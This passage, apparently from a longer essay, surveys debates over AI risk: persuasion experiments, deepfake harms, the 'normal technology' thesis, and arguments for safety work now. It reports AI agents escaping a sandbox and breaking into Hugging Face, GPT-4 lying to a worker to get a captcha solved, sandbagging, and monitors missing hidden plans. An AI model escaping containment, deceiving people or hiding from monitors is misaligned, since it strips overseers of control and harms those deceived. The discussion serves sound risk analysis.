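*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study, and reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of its authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a language model or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. The median chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

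The researchers compared the model with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table shows each group's effect on agreement relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale, and the model's lead over that group.

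| Human persuaders | Their effect | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

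The gap did close when the researchers held the model to human length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the model wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the human limits, the model did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

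Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is good evidence for Bender's view of readers, but it is only correlational, because the researchers varied the speed and length of the model's messages and not their accuracy.

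The study gives less support to the idea that generators do harm because they lack a mind. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account, it made no detectable difference whether a person or a model had made them. A person who could type 294 relevant words in a second might do just as well. The study's findings do come close to Bender's position on responsibility. If an audience can't screen out falsehoods, the accuracy of what it hears will depend on the people who build and deploy the model.

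In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen human canvassers separately tried to persuade participants to give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. Persuading people to give to Save the Children is harmless, but it takes the same skill that a swindler posing as a charity needs.

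### Why the elections of 2024 went better than feared

Studies of deepfakes (convincing fake pictures, video or audio of real people) in the 2024 elections found less harm than people had predicted. This is a serious objection to inferring large effects on the public from the quality of the fakes. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why even a very persuasive system might change little. How many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is, and most people have settled opinions and little attention to spare. It is also hard to get voters to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes without paying them.

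The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the model's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the canvassers nor the model still had a detectable effect on giving after about four and a half months.

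Someone who still expects trouble can reply that a fake video and a long conversation work differently, so the experience of 2024 is weak evidence about chatbots that answer each voter's objections. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. A shift of 1.9 points after several months could also matter in a close election, particularly if people talk to chatbots often. But the experiments measured opinions on policies, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the figure does not translate directly into votes. The evidence supports concern about persuasion at scale more strongly than a forecast that it will decide elections.

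### Pictures and voices

Sexual images and fraud harm individuals, so the mild outcome of the 2024 elections doesn't lessen the harm to their victims. Someone can use an image generator to turn a classmate's social media photograph into a nude picture with her face. The picture humiliates her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. If she is a child, the result is child sexual abuse material based on a real child. Labelling the picture as artificial, a common proposal for political deepfakes, doesn't undo the harm in either case.

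The generator's lack of understanding contributes only partly to this harm, because the person who asks for the likeness supplies the intention. But a human illustrator who received the same request would know what it was for, could refuse it, and would share the blame if he didn't. A generator refuses only if its developers have trained it to or added a filter. This illustrates Bender and Inie's complaint about accountability, because someone at a company decides whether to include the filter.

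In voice fraud, too, the caller knows what he is doing, and the software only has to sound right for a few minutes. He can use a copy of a grandson's voice to ask the grandmother for money, or a cloned face on a video call to get an employee to make a payment. A text generator can also carry on the conversation for him. Swindles and disinformation campaigns have always needed people to do the talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive models to reduce that need.

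Bender's proposal to regulate what people and companies do, rather than imagined thinking machines, fits these cases well. The caller commits fraud whatever software he uses. The harder legal question is what the company that supplied the voice owes the grandmother, who never used its product or agreed to its terms.

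## The argument that danger lies in deployment: AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people put it to use. Voice-cloning software, for example, does no harm until someone uses it to deceive a person over the phone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models are capable and expect them to become much more so, but they don't think capability is dangerous by itself. They also think that putting a system to use usually takes long enough for institutions to influence the outcome. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", but reject the view of AI as a kind of separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

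### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from research on how earlier technologies spread. *Invention* is the development of a new method, such as the language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products. *Diffusion* follows as people adopt the products, learn to use them well and eventually change their organisations and laws to suit them. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives the example of a code editor with built-in AI, which early adopters use to make simple apps for themselves.

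Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and a better model removes only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and conclude that "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

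Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance differs from LeCun's, which relies on what models can't do. A model that planned well would remove much of his case but leave theirs intact. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they warned these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They predict gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. Test scores therefore can't do much to refute them, but evidence about how fast people change the way they work could, and so could a case in which a new capability led almost directly to serious harm.

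### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the word "superintelligence" confuses people. They prefer to split intelligence into "capability and power", where power is the ability to modify one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly argues that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

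An agent's capability comes mostly from its model, but its power depends on what the harness lets the model access. A model may write flawless code for emptying a bank account, but it has no power over the account unless something runs the code and the bank accepts the request. The people who run a system can therefore limit its power, however capable the model becomes.

That works best for capabilities that don't themselves provide access. Hacking is the obvious exception, because a successful intruder gains access that nobody gave him. An agent that is good enough at hacking can turn capability into power, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they got out of their sandbox.

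In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, because they think skilled people are already near the limit in both. The persuasion prediction now looks doubtful, since models did better than elite debaters and charity canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But giving a few pence to charity is a very mild sacrifice, so the results don't refute the prediction.

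### What a test score leaves out

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is very weak evidence of whether it can practise law. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and largely omits skills that are hard to test in a standard format. They think this problem is common, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they now recommend "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long real-world task and the experimenter reports what it did.

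This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment that rest on exam results. It is less reassuring about harm. A law firm can't use a tool that invents one citation in ten, but an attacker can use one that fails nine times out of ten if attempts take little money or effort and failures have few consequences for him.

### Why safety depends on the setting

In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. They compared trying to make a model safe to trying to build a computer that can't be used for bad things, a comparison they repeat in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays. In phishing, for example, swindlers send fraudulent messages to steal information such as passwords. A polite email asking an employee to update her account details could come from a swindler or from her own IT department, and the text might be identical. To tell the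 two apart, a model would need a great deal of private information about the user, which would create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the email later, with spam filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training.

This argument is persuasive about misuse, but some models are still safer than others. If one model tends to delete files to get past an error and another asks the user first, the second is safer in the same harness because of how its developer trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such training has reduced harmful outputs and hinders casual wrongdoers.

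Some outputs are also harmful in any setting, and a sexual picture of a real child is the clearest case. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but it also reports the opposing view that developers can deal with harmful outputs most effectively when they build the model.

### Specific defences for specific risks

If the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another, it makes sense to ask what each kind of harm requires and to block that. Narayanan and Kapoor do this in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Someone with a good explanation of how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, special equipment and practical know-how. They therefore recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking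 of dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

On computer security, "AI as Normal Technology" cites fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

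The precedent is only moderately comforting. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the first internet worms gave attackers an advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, and admit that governments have a poor record of investing in such defences. The speed of AI progress does matter here, because the defences have to be in place before the attackers are ready.

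The May essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but doesn't share Narayanan and Kapoor's calm about its risks. They reply that their arguments about the economy and about misuse are separate. Their economic forecast depends on slow diffusion. Their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" and so could adopt AI quickly even if offices don't.

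### Who sets the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed reply to the original essay. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The group expects this kind of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor described a sepsis-prediction tool to show how safety concerns slow diffusion. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project answered that they were looking at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones would set the pace of diffusion. Doctors had started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to install it. One study found that 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from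 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures probably answer different questions, and neither measures how often AI changed a doctor's decision.

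So far, the economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Thompson's own evidence showed average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In November, Vinsel (2026) wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

Averages are a poor guide to accidents and attacks, however, because a few reckless or hostile users are enough to cause them. The AI Futures Project puts AI companies first among the adopters who matter most, which face little regulation and can use their latest models immediately. It was thinking of companies using AI to speed up their own research. Their own use of AI also matters for another reason, since the break-in at Hugging Face began during a company's own evaluation, with no customer involved.

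### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in 2026

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed their position in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities across fields, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

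The most serious admission is the one about development and testing, because it affects the core of the thesis. A year earlier, "AI as Normal Technology" had argued that risks arise when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". That claim could still hold if a test with live tools counts as a kind of deployment. Danger would then still depend on the setting, and the break-in is good evidence that it does. But the paper's reassurance rested on a long delay between a new capability and its effects, and in a test there may be no delay at all.

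Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay assumed that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gave it important decisions. In its reply, the AI Futures Project warned them about trusting companies and pointed to Grok, X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the AI Futures Project described as untested. One chatbot was thin evidence about a whole industry, but the warning proved more accurate than the essay's assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less relaxed about controlling AI through outside restraints. In 2025 they wrote that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they now call it an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment.

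They think many of their claims have held up, particularly the *continuity hypothesis*, which implies that failures become visible before they do serious harm. The "rogue" agents' behaviour became public while the agents were "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reaction was fierce.

The known incidents fit this description, but they are only the ones that somebody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents surfaced only in the two weeks before they wrote. A visible failure also helps only if people have time to act on it before clumsy agents become competent. That time depends on the speed of capability development, which Narayanan and Kapoor had told readers to worry less about. They leave open whether companies will change their behaviour, and regard it as a test of how useful their framework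 is.

### Is a speculative risk a reason to wait?

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage in pursuit of aims that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They meant that the true risk might be zero and that we could find out through research whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where an estimate of, say, 10% for the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observations are unlikely to change that.

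The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. But that disagreement doesn't erase the distinction, because we know that nuclear weapons exist and work, while people still dispute whether any AI system would behave as the catastrophic scenarios require.

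The group also objects, more convincingly, that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety. In early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative because it rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. The example shows that waiting for proof can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, since by then doctors had already watched the virus spread through one city, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

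Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project says it inferred that they want governments to ignore speculative risks, which they never explicitly said. It replies that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that danger seriously. They can't consistently require a model for one danger and not the other.

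Much of the remaining disagreement is about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an AI that redesigned itself would still face limits outside its design, such as the time it takes to test things safely in the real world, which they say is why self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, a comparison LeCun uses to show how limited today's systems are. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because machines learn inefficiently, which better designs could fix. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself in this way.

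## The argument that current models already merit safety work

By September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were calling the outside control of AI an unsolved problem, which brought them closer to researchers who want safety work done now on the models themselves. These researchers argue that a system's output can do damage no matter what the system understands, and that its makers can't be sure what it can do until they test it. They would also rather study failures while the systems are still fairly weak. They needn't believe that a present-day language model could end the human race, and one of the best known of them doubts that language models will ever match human intelligence.

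### Damage without understanding

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told CNN (2023) that nobody in the field can say whether these systems are conscious. He called such questions "irrelevant to the issue of whether AI systems pose a risk to humanity".

This fits the way economists and many AI researchers define rational behaviour, which Russell explains in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (Carroll, 2020). Suppose a woman's preferences never run in a circle, so that she doesn't prefer sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple and pineapple to sausage. Given this and a few similar conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she chooses as if she always took the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

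expected utility of *a* = Σ *p*(outcome | *a*) × *u*(outcome)

She doesn't have to do the sum or have the numbers in her head. Russell's example is the eyelid, which shuts by reflex when a finger comes too close. Shutting the eye is rational even though nothing in the brain weighs up the pain.

Russell adds that neither people nor machines are fully rational, because the best choice is often far too hard to compute. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model has goals, but it explains why he is willing to study a system's effects without settling what happens inside it.

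Russell's practical example is the software that chooses posts for social media users. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, he said that these algorithms "don't know that human beings exist at all" but still learn to manipulate people. He gave no measurements to support the claim of manipulation. It is harder to dispute that software with no concept of a person can select what billions of people read.

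Russell also recalled an argument on Facebook with LeCun, who had said that somebody would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about maximising clicks, and LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. This is only Russell's account, and LeCun could fairly say that Facebook corrected the mistake, but it did so after the system was in use around the world.

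### Two ways for text to become action

Smith's reassurance that chatbots only talk resembles an older objection. In *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2023) says people commonly object that an AI must affect the physical world "and not just write stuff in text windows" to be truly dangerous. He replies that an AI without robots has an excellent alternative in humans, and that to use them it needs to be capable of social manipulation.

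His examples are early. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and publicly advocated for it. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight and got the worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after some months, but this doesn't protect against cases like the captcha, where the worker's help takes only a minute.

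The harness now gives a model a more direct way to act that doesn't require persuading anyone. A worker can serve as a safeguard by getting suspicious and asking what the puzzle is for, whereas a harness stops only what its rules forbid. However, a developer can add a rule to a harness in an afternoon, which nobody can do with the general public.

### Why developers have to test

We can't tell what a network has learned just from knowing that it was trained to predict. Evolution is a loose comparison. It selected animals for how well they reproduced, yet it produced people who use contraceptives.

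Häggström tests arguments that a model's construction rules out intelligence by asking whether they would also rule it out in people. This weakens the objection that a model is "just multiplication of giant matrices", because a hostile observer could call a brain just cells exchanging signals. The test is good at catching arguments that prove too much, but it can't establish that any model is intelligent. It also can't settle the objection that models lack a picture of the world, which nobody would make about people and which needs experiments to resolve.

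Most questions about what a model can do require testing, even for the company that built it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. According to Häggström's slides, the conclusion was only tentative, that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of this.

Tests give better evidence that an ability exists than that it doesn't. A model that fails in one harness may succeed in another, or it may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Russell made a related point to Pinker, noting that Intel checked its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that gave wrong answers. Engineers can catch such faults with *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. This works for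 arithmetic because everyone agrees on the right answers.

Nobody has a comparable specification for an agent. In his conversation with Carroll, Russell gives the example of a passenger who says "Take me to the airport." If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, she doesn't want a 200-mile detour that gets her there an hour after her flight has left. A human driver fills in unstated conditions like this one without thinking, and a user's request to an agent leaves out just as many.

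### How Russell combines doubt with alarm

Russell's opinion of these methods in 2020 was about as low as LeCun's. He told Pinker that deep learning systems, the large neural networks that include language models, don't really know things and couldn't use what they read in a book to design a radio telescope. His response to claims that making the networks a thousand times larger would produce superhuman intelligence was "I just smile". In 2025 he still doubted that chatbots would lead to human-level AI and thought "we may have reached pretty much the plateau", according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). Yet in October of that year he had signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until developers could build it safely. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported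 his warning that the race could risk human extinction.

These views are compatible because Russell mainly worries about a way of designing machines that predates language models. In what he calls the *standard model*, people give a machine an objective and the machine finds ways to achieve it. Pinker objected that only a stupid system would pursue a single goal regardless of everything else. Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave something out of that ranking.

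A machine can sacrifice something people value if its objective omits it. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a town, which gets *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. If its objective is to maximise *x*, it will choose *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. This requires no hostility toward the town, because any water left there would lower the machine's score. Adding the town to the objective protects the town, but not a river that everyone forgot to include. Russell's own example is the colour of the sky, which nobody lists among human values because nobody is thinking of changing it.

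The harm grows with the machine's power to optimise, wherever that power comes from. Russell can therefore fear a more complete AI system while thinking, as he told CNN, that language models are only one piece of the jigsaw. He told Freethink that the generative tools of the time weren't necessarily a significant threat, but gave people a sense of what riskier systems would be like. His view is a much stronger argument for starting safety work early than for the claim that today's models are dangerous.

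Russell's doubts also complicate the case for starting with language models, because methods fitted to them may not carry over if the dangerous system has a different design. His research is on machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He admits that these machines could fail too, for instance by changing people's preferences.

### Studying failures while they are visible

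In 2020 Russell didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he thought people would probably get early warnings and then either fix the problem or restrict further development. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning he had in mind. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), the agents left tens of thousands of messages recording their plans in detail.

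Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but her practical point doesn't depend on it. She isn't sure that another warning as clear will come in time, because future groups of agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up the problem.

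If she is right, now is a good time to test sandboxes, software that monitors agents, and new kinds of training, because researchers can still see when these methods fail. But a monitor that catches agents that write down their plans may not catch agents that don't. Researchers would need to make their tests progressively harder, for example by training a model to conceal something and seeing whether the monitor finds it.

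### Misuse, loss of control and faster research

People who call for safety work may be worried about quite different things.

In *misuse*, a person supplies the harmful aim. In 2020, Russell named deepfakes and surveillance as examples, and was especially concerned about autonomous weapons. He said that one truckload of small armed drones that choose their own targets could kill a million people, whereas a million rifles need a million soldiers and many more people to feed and transport them. Text generators can also replace human helpers, for example in fraud. Defences against misuse include limits on who gets access and the specific measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

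Bengio and Cotra put more weight on *loss of control*, in which an agent acts without its operators' authorisation and they fail to prevent or stop it. Reducing this risk requires better sandboxes and permissions, and training that makes a model less inclined to get around them.

The remaining worry is that AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project stresses this, as does Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Faster research would matter even if nobody misused a model and no agent escaped. It would also make those two problems harder, because it would leave less time between a visible failure in a weak system and the arrival of a stronger one.

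Evidence for one of these worries is often poor evidence for another. The Hugging Face break-in provides a good deal of evidence about control in badly built tests but almost none about whether AI can improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. That estimate can't be derived from a count of incidents alone, because it also depends on guesses about how fast models will improve and how people will respond.

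### Are the warnings marketing?

In explaining the apocalyptic talk, Bender told El Español that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which AI is inevitable, imminent and all-powerful. She said the public is left to decide whether the supermachine is good or bad, and concludes that it had better buy the product soon. Gebru told Duran that the talk also contains a coded message, that there will be utopia if the right people control the machine and apocalypse if they don't. She connected the recent increase in such talk with defence contracts and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

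Some behaviour fits this well. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk did not sign the October 2025 letter, although Musk still talks about the danger. Russell thinks this is because investors won't tolerate anyone with second thoughts. It is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of an executive who warns about a technology but keeps building it and won't endorse a ban.

Commercial motive is a much weaker explanation for warnings from people with no AI product to sell. Häggström's slides begin with Alan Turing, who said in 1951, before there was an AI industry, that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. Russell's book and research centre on the problem give him some stake in it, but calling for a ban is unlikely to help sell chatbots. Coxon's accusation that his former employers were "gambling with our lives"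 is also unlikely to promote their products.

Gebru also says that the same billionaires have voiced this fear ever since they got involved in AI, long before any sale of shares was near, and that the companies are now using it as an excuse *not* to sell shares. If a warning counts as self-serving whether or not a company goes ahead with a sale, the timing of the sale can't be evidence for her theory.

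A company's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it matters when the company is the only source for the facts, as it often is for what happens in its own tests. OpenAI brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, although investigators a company invites are less independent than ones it can't refuse.

### What would count against the argument

Pinker complained that worries about extinction can justify anything. Expected loss is the probability of a disaster times its size, so if somebody treats the size as practically infinite, we must act on any probability above zero. By that reasoning, he said, we should guard against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. He also argued that chasing the wrong worry does harm, as when fear of nuclear power held back a technology that could have done a great deal against climate change.

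Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. This is a fair answer to the comparison, but it doesn't establish how probable the danger is. The case for safety work on current models doesn't need that probability, because a better sandbox is worth having even if it only prevents ordinary break-ins.

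Estimates such as Hubinger's are hard to refute by waiting. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, one that the chance of extinction within ten years is 10% and the other that it is 0.1%. The probability of surviving the decade is 0.9 on the first view and 0.999 on the second. If humanity does survive, her confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%.

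The more specific claims are easier to test, and several findings would count against them:

- In controlled trials, people who try to carry out a harmful task do no better with a model than with a search engine and some patience.
- Agents with wide access and long jobs stay within their instructions, and do so more reliably as models become more capable.
- AI companies hand over a growing share of their research to models, but progress doesn't get any faster.
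- Safety methods that work on one generation of models regularly fail on the next, so that early work buys little.

The last of these would leave the danger as it was and remove a main reason for starting with weak systems.

Cotra's point about hidden tracks complicates the second test, because an absence of incidents could mean either that agents behave well or that nobody catches them misbehaving. Investigators can distinguish the two by staging violations and counting how many the monitors detect. If the monitors catch nearly all the staged violations, including well-hidden ones, but find few real ones, that is good evidence of safety. Pinker's complaint would be fair against someone who still attributed the lack of real violations to better concealment and could name no check that would change her mind.

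## Does pattern matching limit what a model can do?

The argument that pattern-matchers can't do much harm depends on the strong sense of the term, in which a system has learned neither a general procedure nor a model of the situation its text describes. Such a system would do well on problems that resemble its training data and fail on others that can be solved by the same method. Researchers have found many failures that look like this, but it is less clear what they prove, because a system can also get a puzzle wrong for reasons unrelated to pattern matching.

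### School arithmetic with the numbers changed

One check is to change the details of a problem that a model gets right. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Anyone who knows how to solve one version can solve all 50, but the models' scores varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B. On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored on the high side of their own range, which suggests that some of those questions had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped on the new versions.

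Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models of 2024 imitated reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

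*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates 20 models and finds that the changed versions had a statistically significant effect on only 8. With just 100 questions, chance alone gives the score of a model with 80% true accuracy a standard error of 4 points. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. The harder arithmetic partly or fully explains several of the declines. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

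Two models are enough to show that a language model can be a pattern-matcher in the strong sense, but not that language models in general are. The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, since larger numbers can't explain why a model subtracts small kiwis. Almost every number matters in school exercises, so learning to use them all suits a model's training data.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed evidence for the strong sense comes from an old puzzle. A stack of *n* disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 have to go to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move again to get back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

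*M*(*n*) = 2 × *M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, so *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Eight disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The method is the same at every size, so a short program can print the whole solution:

```
def move(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(start, "to", end)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, end)

move(15, 1, 2, 3)
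```

This makes the puzzle a good test of whether a model has learned a procedure. Someone who can follow the method for five disks should be able to follow it for ten, given enough time and paper.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at around eight disks, and beyond a certain size they never succeeded.

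As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but performance still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested Claude on River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude's answers went wrong after about four. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude made around 100 correct moves before its first mistake. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models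 may have been trained on few of them. If so, the models' success depended more on familiarity with the puzzle than on the length of the solution, as we would expect if they were pattern matchers in the strong sense.

### Long answers and impossible puzzles

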